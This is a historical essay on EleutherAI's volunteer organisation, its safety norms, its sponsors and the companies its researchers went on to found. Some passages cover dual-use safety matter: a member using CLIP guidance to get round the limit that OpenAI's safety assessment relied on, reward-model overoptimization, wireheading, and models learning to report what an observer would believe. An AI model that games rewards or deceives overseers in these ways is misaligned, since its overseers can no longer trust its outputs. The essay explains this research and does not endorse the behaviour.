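In a volunteer group, a safeguard could also fail without anyone opposing it or deciding to drop it. The Radioactive Lab, a group within EleutherAI, wanted to mark EleutherAI's models so that people could trace them. It started from a published method that makes small, coordinated changes to training images so that any model trained on them picks up a statistical trace. The lab hoped to do the same with text. In January 2021, EleutherAI listed the project as "reworking after feedback", but Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the last change to its code to 23 December 2020. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version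 0.1 only reproduced the original method, and the developers had not fully checked that it worked. EleutherAI published its first language models three months after the last code change and did not mention the lab in its retrospective that July. It never explained why the work had stopped.

Small projects could bypass the leaders. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI published a set of image-generating models. By EleutherAI's account, OpenAI was willing to publish them only because it believed the models could not draw anything outside the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later, a member known as RiversHaveWings got round that limit with CLIP, another OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. The image models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, RiversHaveWings's program pushed the picture towards a higher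 CLIP score, so users could type a description and get an image of it.

The program ran in a notebook on Google's Colab service, so its author didn't need the group's hardware or anyone's approval. It may well have done no harm, but in under a week it overturned the safety assessment behind another laboratory's release, and nobody at EleutherAI had the job of asking whether that mattered. Any veto the leaders had was over hardware, so it didn't cover ideas that needed little computing power.

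### The alignment channels

EleutherAI said in 2021 that safety had always been a primary motivation. But Curtis Huebner, who later helped to run the institute, wrote in EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* (2023) that although many core members thought alignment was important, it "was not the primary focus". He said they mostly talked about it in one channel while working on other things.

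Both statements can be true, since people may do one kind of work for the sake of another. The early pages mostly support Huebner. EleutherAI's *About Us* didn't mention alignment, and its *FAQ* listed alignment as one of two areas that particularly needed more people. But the *FAQ* also credits Leahy with an alignment vision, so the aim existed early on.

The single channel grew into a section of the server, where members ran reading groups. One group, on interpretability, invited researchers to present their papers. Another taught newcomers using a modified version of a course by the researcher Richard Ngo on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). Unlike most of EleutherAI, these groups met by voice, so they left much less of a public record than the engineering did.

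In 2021, Gao wrote the group's first post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment. He argued that a model that could predict text perfectly would have to represent the people and events that produced it, so language models might become dangerous just by getting larger. He also warned that this might happen with little warning. A model reduces its errors fastest by learning grammar and common facts, so its reasoning could stay poor for a long time and then improve suddenly. Among other things, he proposed finding a large model's internal representation of human values and using it to train other systems, which he gave about a 10% chance of working.

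Members also entered a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. But if people train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to describe what a person watching the camera would believe. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the contest in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. EleutherAI reports that some of its members won prizes and honourable mentions, but doesn't say how many. The organizers had already considered most of the approaches submitted, so an award suggests competence more than a breakthrough.

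The rest of the server produced far more. EleutherAI counted 28 papers, dozens of models and 10 published codebases from the eighteen months to the end of 2022. None of the five papers it highlighted was about alignment, although one on predicting protein shapes included interpretability work. In late 2022, Phang and colleagues still described the group's own interpretability research as unpublished. In 2021, members used some idle hardware to train GPT-J-6B and some to run a chat bot that had drawn over 35,000 pictures by July.

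This comparison somewhat understates the alignment work, because researchers in that field often published forum posts instead of papers, and much of their work needed no processors. EleutherAI doesn't mention refusing hardware to any safety project. Still, by the end of 2022 the collective had built a great deal that it said would help safety research, but had done rather little of that research itself.

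Recruitment helps explain the imbalance. In *Get Involved*, EleutherAI wrote that it most needed people who could build deep learning systems, and it did not ask whether they cared about safety. Horace He, a contributor, wrote in 2021 that those who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". The founders did persuade some of them to care about safety. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who later became one of the three people running the institute, wrote that the server had made him focus on AI safety for the first time in his life. But a group that recruits for engineering skill and teaches people about safety afterwards will also train many who never come to care about it.

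### Dull work and stolen ideas

Volunteers often lost interest. Phang and colleagues admit that keeping people committed was a challenge, and that members sometimes delivered work late or not at all. EleutherAI compared running the group to "herding cats" and said Leahy started a company partly because it is hard to make unpaid people do boring things. This hurts safety more than model-building because so much safety work is boring, and few volunteers will check a finished model for problems when they could be training the next one.

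Interpretability projects stalled for the same reason. Early in 2022, Biderman and two others developed the Tuned Lens, which shows how a model's prediction of the next token changes at each layer. One of them started a company, the others were busy, and the work stalled. Nora Belrose, who had got involved after a friend told her about research in one of the server's channels, then picked it up and turned it into several new projects. Because the channels were public, a newcomer could revive an abandoned project, but EleutherAI couldn't rely on that happening.

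The group's public chat also let strangers take ideas without giving credit. Phang and colleagues worried that companies with more money could carry out an idea from the chat faster than the volunteers who had thought of it. Members sometimes responded by citing their own tweets as proof that they had the idea first, or by writing up findings on the group's blog. They decided to accept these losses so they could keep working in public. But the risk went beyond lost credit, because a company could just as easily take an idea that its authors would have preferred to keep quiet.

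### Infohazards in an open server

Gao's forum post shows EleutherAI's reliance on its members' discretion at its best. He considered whether writing about the effects of scale might encourage people to build larger models, and concluded that the GPT-3 paper had already done so. His reasoning was sensible, but he was judging his own post, and a less careful member would have had the same freedom.

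In 2022, Leahy wrote that the group had run into difficulties with infohazards. He thought it had done "an astoundingly good job" of not promoting every discovery, given how open it was, but that there were obvious limits to what such a group could contain. What mattered most to him was whether a group was public or private by default. An idea is out as soon as somebody types it on a public server, so it is too late to discuss whether to share it. If a group keeps things private by default, somebody has to decide to publish and can ask others first.

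If EleutherAI's leaders did keep discoveries quiet, they must have discussed them in the few private channels, in direct messages or away from the server, outside the open system they recommended to others. At Conjecture, Leahy and his colleagues made secrecy the default and published the company's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) a few months after its launch. EleutherAI was two years old by then and still relied on norms.

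### When the founders left

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture in early 2022. For a while, they continued to moderate the server and help choose its projects, though they had less time for it, and then they formally stepped down. In his farewell note, Leahy wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" for EleutherAI to his trusted friends. Such a handover is strange in a group with a flat structure. It suggests that he had held real authority all along and had largely chosen his successors himself.

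That authority had done some good for safety. It got the server discussing safety, which most of its engineers would not have raised themselves, and if Leahy's account is right, it kept some discoveries out of circulation. It was much less effective at getting safety research done, because the leaders could persuade volunteers but not assign them work. It also belonged to particular people rather than to any office or rule. After he left, Leahy wrote that he strongly expected EleutherAI to go on avoiding releases that advanced the most capable AI, but he could not ensure it. The group was lucky that his successors largely shared his concern about alignment, since nothing in its arrangements required them to.

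It was also unclear who had to follow the norms. In a 2022 paper, Phang and colleagues described CarperAI, a team that built tools for RLHF (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), as a laboratory within EleutherAI. CarperAI's founder, Louis Castricato, co-wrote the paper. Leahy later wrote that CarperAI had grown out of EleutherAI but was independent of it. When people decide for themselves whether they are members, a team can use the collective's name and recruit from its server while no one can say whether the collective's rules apply to it.

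In May 2023, EleutherAI put a rule for new projects in writing in Huebner's essay. People had to be enthusiastic about a project, and it had to be one that EleutherAI was especially well placed to do or that others were neglecting. The group also had to believe that the work would not increase the existential risk from AI overall, and it promised to check this even for projects meant to help alignment. It did not say who would check.

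## What did EleutherAI's sponsors give, and what did they get back?

EleutherAI's leaders owed much of their influence to hardware, and sponsors supplied the hardware for its large models. Google lent the group processors from the start, the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the GPUs for its largest model, and Stability AI later gave it computing power and paid some of its staff. In return, the sponsors got publicity, customers, employees and, in one case, a week's head start on a new model. Critics suspect that the wish to please sponsors also held back safety work, though there is no public sign that any sponsor asked for this. The form of the support probably mattered more than anything the sponsors wanted, because processor time can be used to train models but not to pay researchers.

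### Google's processors

Leahy got his processors through the TPU Research Cloud, a programme in which Google lends researchers its AI chips, called TPUs, for free. Google asks them to publish what they do with the chips and to send it feedback. EleutherAI already meant to publish everything, so the conditions were no burden. In its early months the group turned down offers of money and relied on the TPUs.

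Google stood to gain because its TPU chips compete with Nvidia's GPUs, which far more researchers know how to use. Volunteers who publish working code for TPUs make them easier for others to adopt. In 2020 EleutherAI's members struggled with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for spreading one model over many TPUs. Ben Wang and others then wrote simpler code with JAX, a newer Google library, and used it to train GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI (2021) still criticized its sponsor publicly, calling Google's documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare".

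The TPUs were still too few for the group's goal of building a model the size of GPT-3. According to VentureBeat, members calculated that training one on them would take more than two years. They had chosen this goal before they had any sponsor except Google, and they now needed a sponsor that could provide more computing power.

### CoreWeave's bargain

CoreWeave's founders started in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency ethereum on GPUs, and later rented GPUs to other businesses. VentureBeat reported that the company approached EleutherAI around the end of 2020. On 2 January 2021, Biderman told members of the server that CoreWeave had agreed to provide the GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", distil the model and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other.

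To distil a model is to train a smaller one to imitate its answers, which makes it cheaper to run. The group hoped for a copy about a tenth of the original size. Biderman said that distilling the model and publishing it "were already things we had planned", and that CoreWeave shared the group's enthusiasm for open source and for breaking Microsoft's monopoly. (Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3.)

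CoreWeave also had a business reason to want the weights published, and nobody hid it. VentureBeat wrote that the company wanted a model its customers could use and serve, and The Batch reported that it planned to host the model for paying customers. A company that rents out GPUs benefits from any free model that needs many GPUs to run.

The chip shortage then delayed the hardware. Leahy began joking that every time someone asked for a date, it moved back a week. After CoreWeave finished its cluster, members still spent two weeks getting the fast network between the machines to work properly.

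The finished cluster had 96 GPUs, too few to copy GPT-3 in a reasonable time. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. GPT-3 has almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B, but OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion for GPT-NeoX-20B, so a copy would have needed about six and a half times the computation. GPT-NeoX-20B took eleven weeks to train, so the copy would have occupied the same machines for well over a year.

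EleutherAI therefore delivered a model about a ninth of the size it had promised, and its second retrospective doesn't mention a distilled version. CoreWeave seems to have accepted this. It called its investment "a no-brainer" in *NLP as a Service*. There is no record that CoreWeave complained, though a sponsor that wanted to direct the group's work would have had good grounds to do so by then.

### What the processor time was worth

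Black and colleagues tracked their electricity use, so they published enough detail to price the gift. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 1,830 hours on twelve servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs:

12 × 8 × 1,830 = 175,680 GPU-hours

At the time, Amazon's list price for a machine with eight such GPUs was $32.77 an hour, or about $4.10 per GPU. At that rate, the training run would have cost about $720,000. Scaling experiments, testing and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the whole cluster, which brings the total to 264,000 GPU-hours and about $1.08 million.

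This is probably too high, because large customers rarely pay Amazon's list price. CoreWeave advertised prices up to 80% below those of the big cloud companies, and at the full discount the total would be about $216,000. It is harder to say what the gift cost CoreWeave, because the company owned the machines but could presumably have rented them to somebody else during a shortage.

Volunteers would have found it very hard to pay even the lower figure. The paper has seventeen authors, so each would have owed about $13,000, or $64,000 at Amazon's price. Even the few hundred euros Leahy spent on copying GPT-2 had been a lot for a student.

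The group was also short of money for much smaller things. Black and colleagues wanted to test GPT-3 with five worked examples in each prompt, as they had done with their own model, but they could not afford OpenAI's fees. They had just used processor time worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they couldn't convert any of it into cash to pay for the test or anyone's salary.

### GooseAI's head start

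EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before publishing its weights, as "a thank you to our generous compute donors". On the day of the announcement, 2 February 2022, CoreWeave (2022) began selling access to the model through GooseAI, a joint venture with Anlatan. Anlatan's subscription service for writing stories with AI, NovelAI, already ran on EleutherAI's models. GooseAI's customers paid to have its servers continue their text, so they didn't need their own GPUs. The service took its name from an April 2021 joke in which EleutherAI pretended to rebrand itself as GooseAI.

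Biderman had not listed a delay among the terms a year earlier. The week's delay is the clearest documented case of a sponsor's interest changing what EleutherAI did, though it did no obvious harm. Critics had wanted the group to give vetted safety researchers early access to its models. EleutherAI could evidently stage a release when it had a reason to, but here it gave the early access to paying customers.

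The sponsor's sales pitch also conflicted with the group's advice. EleutherAI called the model a research artifact and recommended against using it in a product "without careful consideration". CoreWeave's press release offered the model to businesses as a "plug-and-play" service that would cut their costs by over 70%. EleutherAI couldn't have prevented this, because its licence let anyone sell access to the model, but it also sent its readers to GooseAI to try the model.

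The collective and its sponsor also shared people. Wes Brown, an engineer who had worked on NovelAI, told EleutherAI that he was brought in to help with CoreWeave's network for the training run and then helped build GooseAI's servers. This overlap made for good technical support, but it also meant that some of the people closest to the model had a commercial interest in its release.

CoreWeave's largest gain was probably expertise. According to All Global News' *CoreWeave IPO*, the company gave EleutherAI its GPUs in return for guidance on training AI, a field in which it had little experience. Co-founder Brian Venturo recalled that CoreWeave at first only wanted to learn how the infrastructure worked. But many people around EleutherAI were starting AI companies, and some became paying customers. Best of AI's *CoreWeave co-founder explains how a closet of crypto mining GPUs* traces the company's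 later business with Stability AI and OpenAI to the partnership.

When CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it had 250,000 GPUs and about $2 billion in annual revenue. Its founders may have exaggerated EleutherAI's part in the company's rise. NBC New York's *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI* (2025) attributes the rise to Nvidia's backing and to a contract with Microsoft after the launch of ChatGPT, and doesn't mention EleutherAI.

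If Venturo is right, though, the group helped create a major supplier of computing power to the companies it was worried about. EleutherAI had rules against publishing models that surpassed the state of the art, but none about what it taught its sponsors. There was so much money in AI by 2023 that CoreWeave would probably have soon learned the same things from others, so EleutherAI may only have saved it a year or so.

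### Stability AI as sponsor and employer

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, was active on EleutherAI's server. The anonymous critics who wrote about Leahy in 2023 reported that Mostaque recruited much of his first team there, and many of the server's image researchers went to work for him. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and Stability's language model StableLM the following April. Like CoreWeave, Stability gained skilled people and a good reputation among open-source developers, but it took far more people than CoreWeave did.

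After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, so many leading members left that the rest wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to rebuild it as a non-profit institute and helping contributors find funding to work for it part-time. EleutherAI said that Stability made much of this possible, but did not say how much money or computing power the company gave.

Some of the support took the form of jobs. EleutherAI was not yet a legal entity, so it could not sign employment contracts. According to the anonymous critics, Stability employed key members of the group directly, in an arrangement they believed resembled fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established organisation, normally a charity, hires people and handles money for a project that has no legal form of its own. Stability was a company with about $100 million from investors, and it could in principle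 have dismissed or reassigned the people running EleutherAI.

There is no sign that Stability used this power to change their research. The arrangement was also brief, since the new institute began employing its own staff in 2023. But the critics also said that Mostaque sat on the institute's board. When EleutherAI announced the institute, it named Leahy and the researcher Colin Raffel as directors but did not give a full list.

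In February 2023, Mostaque said that EleutherAI had basically split in two, with its capabilities researchers at his company, Stability, and its alignment researchers at Conjecture. He left out the members who had stayed at EleutherAI, some of whom were doing interpretability research with Stability's help.

The best evidence of that help is the Pythia family of models. The Pythia paper thanks Stability for the computing power used to train them. One set of eight models took about 136,000 GPU-hours, and the group trained two sets, one on the Pile and one on a version with duplicate passages removed. At Amazon's list price, both sets together would have cost about $1.1 million, roughly the same as everything CoreWeave provided for GPT-NeoX-20B. None of the Pythia models was the largest or best available, so a sponsor that only wanted impressive models would have had little reason to support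 them.

Stability could not afford this generosity for long. In March 2024, Forbes reported that the company had expected to spend about $99 million on computing in 2023 while earning about $11 million, and that it had fallen behind on its bills to Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Mostaque resigned as chief executive that month. Stability then laid off some staff, and in June investors including Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put in new money and appointed Prem Akkaraju to run it.

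EleutherAI got through the crisis partly because it had moved its staff to its own payroll a year earlier. It had also found other donors. In 2023, The Decoder listed Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and the investor Nat Friedman as donors alongside Stability. EleutherAI's interpretability researchers kept publishing through 2024, but the institute shrank. In March 2023 it said over twenty regular contributors were working full-time, more than its whole staff today. Stability's troubles may explain some of that decline, but no public account shows how much.

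Stability also backed CarperAI, the RLHF team that had come out of the server. At the end of 2022 the team had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. It published the last version of trlX, its main software library, in mid-2023, several months before Mostaque resigned. Money may not have been the only reason the releases stopped, but a team with one large backer had less protection than an institute with half a dozen. Stability had supported LAION too, so one company's overspending put several open research groups at risk.

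### Did the wish to please sponsors hold back safety work?

The anonymous critics conjectured that EleutherAI's supporters mainly wanted access to powerful language models and had limited interest in safety. They reasoned that EleutherAI had an incentive to give these supporters what they wanted, because it needed them to train still larger models. They offered GooseAI as their example.

No public record shows that a sponsor told EleutherAI to drop or postpone a safety project, which would be the simplest form of funding pressure. The terms that Biderman announced covered only the model, its distillation and acknowledgment of the sponsor. Neither of the group's retrospectives describes such a request, and the critics, who had spoken to people in the field and were looking for faults, did not report one. Private messages could show otherwise, but former members have since gone to many employers,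 and some have been frank about the group's failings, so an outright instruction would probably have come out by now.

Members might also have guessed what their sponsors wanted without being told. The year 2021 allows a rough test of this, because CoreWeave's cluster wasn't ready for most of it and EleutherAI could not deliver the promised model. If the wish to please CoreWeave had been keeping members away from safety research, they should have done more of it during the delay. Gao did write his forum post on the dangers of scale, but other members trained GPT-J-6B, generated pictures and tried to reproduce AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They owed CoreWeave none of this work. The test isn't clean, because they still had to finish the code for the large model, but it suggests that their own interests drew them away from safety at least as strongly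 as any sponsor did.

The stronger case against the sponsors is that they supported training models more than studying them. EleutherAI planned to train large models and then study them. Training mainly required GPUs, while the research afterward mostly required people with time. Black and colleagues listed studies that they hoped GPT-NeoX-20B would make possible. For example, a researcher could prompt it to imitate a character with a goal, then check whether the character is less prone to seeking power than a system trained by rewards. A study like that would have taken months of skilled work, but the companies that supplied the group in 2021 were giving it processors rather than money for wages.

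Receiving processors rather than money would have tilted EleutherAI towards training models even if every sponsor had cared deeply about alignment. Volunteers with a cluster to use could see exactly what to do next, while those who wanted to study alignment had to find their own time for it, usually after a day's work at a paid job. The group bears some of the responsibility, since it had turned down money in its early months. It may have done so to protect its independence, but the support it accepted instead was the least useful kind for alignment research, the second part of its plan.

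EleutherAI can reply that it had planned to train these models all along, and the record supports this. Its founders set out to copy GPT-3 six months before the deal with CoreWeave, which asked for little that they did not already want to do. Without CoreWeave, they would not necessarily have turned to alignment research. They might have kept trying to train a large model on TPUs, or lost interest and quit. The sponsors left EleutherAI's plan intact, but in 2021 they made the first part, training large models, far easier than the second, alignment research.

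Stability's support is the best evidence that a commercial sponsor could help with the second part as well. By the end of 2022, nearly a dozen people at EleutherAI were working on interpretability papers. Nora Belrose, who had revived the Tuned Lens, wrote that she "definitely couldn't have done" much of her work without the group's computing power and volunteers. Members also started Alignment-Minetest, a project to modify an open-source video game to watch for wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. Stability, a venture-funded company, was supplying the group and paying some of its staff when this work began.

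Pythia fits the older pattern in one respect, because it too was a set of training runs whose results companies could use. In 2023 the software company Databricks built a commercial chatbot model, Dolly 2.0, on the largest Pythia model. Stability's motives may have been no less self-interested than CoreWeave's, but it paid people as well as lending machines, and safety research increased when it did so.

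The sponsor's money may not have caused EleutherAI's turn towards interpretability, since other groups' releases had also given it less reason to train large models. Biderman, who was now setting the group's direction, had wanted to build Pythia for most of a year. She might have made the same change under any sponsor willing to leave the choice to her.

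## Why did EleutherAI's alignment researchers leave in 2022, and did their companies keep the aim?

Many of EleutherAI's alignment researchers had left by the time Stella Biderman turned the group towards interpretability in late 2022. Some kept working on alignment. Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, a London company that pursued alignment for about three years, never found a dependable income, and closed in 2026. Leo Gao continued his research at OpenAI. Others joined companies that wanted people who could build models, for jobs that had little to do with safety.

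### The "identity crisis"

After EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, its leaders began to leave for new employers, and the members who stayed active spent most of their time on projects organized by other groups. People had come to EleutherAI's server largely to watch researchers at work and talk to them. As the research moved elsewhere, they followed it, which left even less to watch. From April to July 2022, EleutherAI itself led almost nothing except the writing of a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a program that turns captions into pictures. Its members had built the program in spring 2021, and people outside the group had been using it ever since.

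Money was part of the reason researchers left. The volunteers had learned to train a large model across many GPUs, which few people outside the biggest companies could do, and their success had made this skill known. Biderman also had offers from companies that build language models, but she turned them down because she didn't think it right to stop working on open-source AI.

A better salary can't explain every departure, though. Leahy left partly so that he could pay other people to do the dull work that volunteers avoided. Biderman and another leading member spent much of mid-2022 on BigScience, where most of the participants were also volunteers, so they went for the work. There they met Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel, who all became prominent contributors to EleutherAI's later projects.

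| Who left | Where they went | What they did there | What happened to their safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | Conjecture | Interpretability, then AI systems with known limits | It moved with them, and parts of it outlived the company |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Alignment research | It moved and continued |
| Ben Wang | OpenAI | Language model research | Wang was known for building models, so there was little to move |
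| Louis Castricato | CarperAI | Tools for RLHF | The tools served safety and capabilities research alike |
| Most of the image researchers | Stability AI | Image generators | They had not been working on alignment |

Safety work that ended outright is harder to find. The closest case is the Tuned Lens project, which stalled, but Nora Belrose revived it within the year. The reading groups continued, and Gao still joined discussions on the server. EleutherAI mainly lost people who could start new alignment research.

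### CarperAI and the two uses of RLHF

Louis Castricato had been working on preference learning, in which a model learns to predict which texts people will like. By the end of 2021 he had finished one such project and found a single Discord channel too small for his plans. OpenAI had recently made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and nobody was building an open-source equivalent. Castricato set up CarperAI in spring 2022 to build one, with backing from Stability AI.

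OpenAI had made InstructGPT with RLHF. In this method, people first read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, but subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

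Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, helped develop RLHF as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method also makes models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. So giving away good RLHF software helps both alignment researchers, who need to study the method, and any company that wants to sell a chatbot.

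CarperAI did not try to separate these uses. According to EleutherAI, CarperAI wanted every academic and commercial laboratory to be able to use RLHF, and it gave away trlX for that purpose. Its other library, OpenELM, had no obvious connection with safety. OpenELM used a language model to propose changes to programs and kept the changes that worked best.

Leahy had a low opinion of RLHF as a solution to alignment. In 2023 he said that companies using it were "putting a nice little mask" on systems that remained alien underneath. If he was right, CarperAI was distributing a method that made models look safer and sell better without making them safe. I think that criticism of CarperAI goes too far, because researchers can't find out where RLHF fails unless they can run it, and in 2022 few people outside the large companies could.

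After the trlX releases stopped, developers moved to other free libraries, such as Hugging Face's TRL. Castricato later co-founded SynthLabs, another company that works on training models from feedback. CarperAI can hardly have abandoned a safety priority, since its stated purpose was to spread a method. The team lasted little more than a year after its launch, but by then other people had its software.

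### Leo Gao at OpenAI

Gao's first major paper at OpenAI was about a flaw in RLHF. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model optimized hard enough for its score may produce bad answers that score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how quickly this happens. Measuring it directly would have required a vast number of human judgements, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements. They then optimized language models to score highly on the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

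At first both scores rose. Then the imitators' scores kept rising while the large model's score fell. When the researchers generated many answers and picked the one that an imitator liked best, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The αd term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the βd² term is the damage from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further selection makes the answers worse.

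This was alignment research as EleutherAI used the term, since it dealt with a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal. OpenAI had far more hardware, as well as paid colleagues and private models to experiment on, so Gao could probably do more of this research there than as a volunteer. But OpenAI could also use the result to train a better chatbot, and it was building the kind of system that EleutherAI's founders feared. Gao's move kept the research going but let OpenAI decide what to publish and when to stop.

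### Conjecture's terms with its investors

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company of more than 30 people working on the software behind Tezos, a cryptocurrency. Conjecture launched in March 2022 with its three founders and five employees in a shared office in London. By the end of the year it had 18 full-time staff.

The anonymous critics who wrote about Leahy in 2023 put Conjecture's funding at about $10 million, most of it commercial investment. The backers included Nat Friedman, who also gave to EleutherAI; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

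The founders argued that a company with products could raise money faster than a charity and, if many investors were interested, could choose those who supported its mission. The founders had no particular product in mind, but mentioned access to models, interpretability tools and ordinary business software as possibilities. They did not intend to make the most capable AI more capable, and did not think they would have to do so to earn a profit.

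To keep investors from changing these plans, the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares. Leahy held the only board seat. If the board grew, he would have three votes and every other director one, so it would take at least four directors to outvote him. Leahy said the founders had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. Investors could complain about a decision or refuse to put in more money, but they could not overrule it.

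Conjecture also reversed EleutherAI's habit of working in public. Its infohazard policy classed every project and idea as secret (for named individuals only), private (for a team or other chosen group) or public. Staff could not publish work without an internal review, and Conjecture would not release models by default. Leahy argued that people working seriously on alignment would almost certainly stumble on ways to make models more capable. He said one reason companies can't get more use out of their models is that the models don't reliably do what people want.

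Leahy was Conjecture's infohazard coordinator and the only person with access to everything. This was a sensible way to contain dangerous ideas, but it kept employees from judging the company's work as a whole. EleutherAI had given nobody the job of looking for dangerous projects, while Conjecture gave it to one person whose judgement few others could check. The critics added that Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel the policy. Many organisations praised it in private, according to Conjecture, but none publicly adopted anything similar.

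### What the researchers found in 2022

Conjecture began with interpretability, where its founders' experience with large models was most useful. Its researchers concentrated on polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might be active for both legal language and recipes, so its activity alone doesn't show which one the model is processing.

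In their first large project, Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed that researchers should describe neural networks by regions called polytopes rather than by neurons. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a huge number of these flat-sided regions, and within each one the network performs only simple linear arithmetic. In another project, researchers applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in which a table of numbers stretches its input, to a model's tables of weights. When they translated those directions into words, many matched recognizable groups of related terms.

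Sharkey and others then tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They started from the theory that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, and that it can do so because only a few concepts matter at any moment. An SAE tries to recover the concepts. It takes the list of neuron activations x and computes a much longer list f, none of whose entries can be negative. It then uses f to build a copy x̂ of the original list. Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity as small as possible:

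|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is large if the copy is poor. The second is large if many entries of f are active at once, and λ sets how much weight this part gets. To keep both small, the SAE has to reconstruct each set of activations from a few entries, and the researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one concept. They tested this on artificial data, where they had chosen the concepts and so could check the answers. They then tried it on a small language model, with less certain results, and published an interim report in December 2022.

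SAEs became one of the most popular methods in interpretability over the next two years. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, Beren (2026), who had worked at Conjecture, lists having "helped start the SAE boom" as a career achievement. The claim is fair as long as "helped" doesn't imply that the boom depended on Conjecture. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, since the 1990s, and researchers at Anthropic were working towards the same method, so the boom would probably have come anyway.

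Conjecture's most widely discussed publication was an essay with no experiments. In it, two people writing together as janus argued that a language model resembles a simulator. Because the model has learned to continue any kind of text, it can produce an honest doctor or a scheming villain depending on the prompt, but neither character is the model itself. This matters to alignment because a character's apparent goals may be a poor guide to what the model will do under another prompt. Some researchers found the idea clarifying, but others said they already thought this way. Conjecture later concluded that it had put too much effort into the essay.

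Conjecture also tried to bring new people into the field. Adam Shimi ran an incubator there, Refine, to train independent alignment researchers, but it did not achieve its aims. Conjecture was more useful as a host and London fiscal sponsor for MATS and ARENA, two training programmes for alignment researchers.

In its first year, Conjecture prioritized safety by the measures an outsider can check. Most of its staff worked on alignment, its publications were about alignment, and it withheld its models. Its 2022 work was weaker as research than as evidence of intent, and the company admitted this.

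### The failed funding round and Verbalize

Conjecture hoped to fund more research with a second round of money from people who shared its concerns, mostly donors and investors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The anonymous critics said that the round largely failed, that the safety-minded funders who contributed gave much less than Conjecture had asked for, and that the company turned back to venture capital.

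In August 2022 Conjecture discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, and with about fifteen people it had authorized to recommend grants. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed too. The critics did not say whether the funders had turned Conjecture down before the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy made it harder to raise money for AI safety, because it removed one of the field's largest donors and frightened others.

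At a rough estimate, Conjecture's $10 million would have lasted about 27 months without other income, before any spending on GPUs. The company had promised pay competitive with that of the largest technology companies, and it had at least 22 employees by mid-2023. If each cost $200,000 a year, including tax and office space, the total would be $4.4 million a year. Conjecture survived longer than 27 months, so it must have spent less, raised more or earned something.

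In early 2023 Conjecture released its first product, a speech-to-text tool called Verbalize. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI gave away. Several established companies also sold similar services, so Verbalize was easy to replace. The critics estimated that a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products. Verbalize did nothing for alignment, but it didn't add to the danger either, because good transcription software already existed. The founders had kept their promise to earn money without making the most capable AI more capable.

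### The turn to cognitive emulation

In November 2022, Conjecture moved from interpretability to a plan it called cognitive emulation, or CoEm. As Buteau summarizes it in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the company wanted to build useful AI out of small reasoning steps like those a person would take. Each step could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as developers understood what it did and its limits. Users would be able to follow how the whole system had reached a result and check that this account matched what the system had done.

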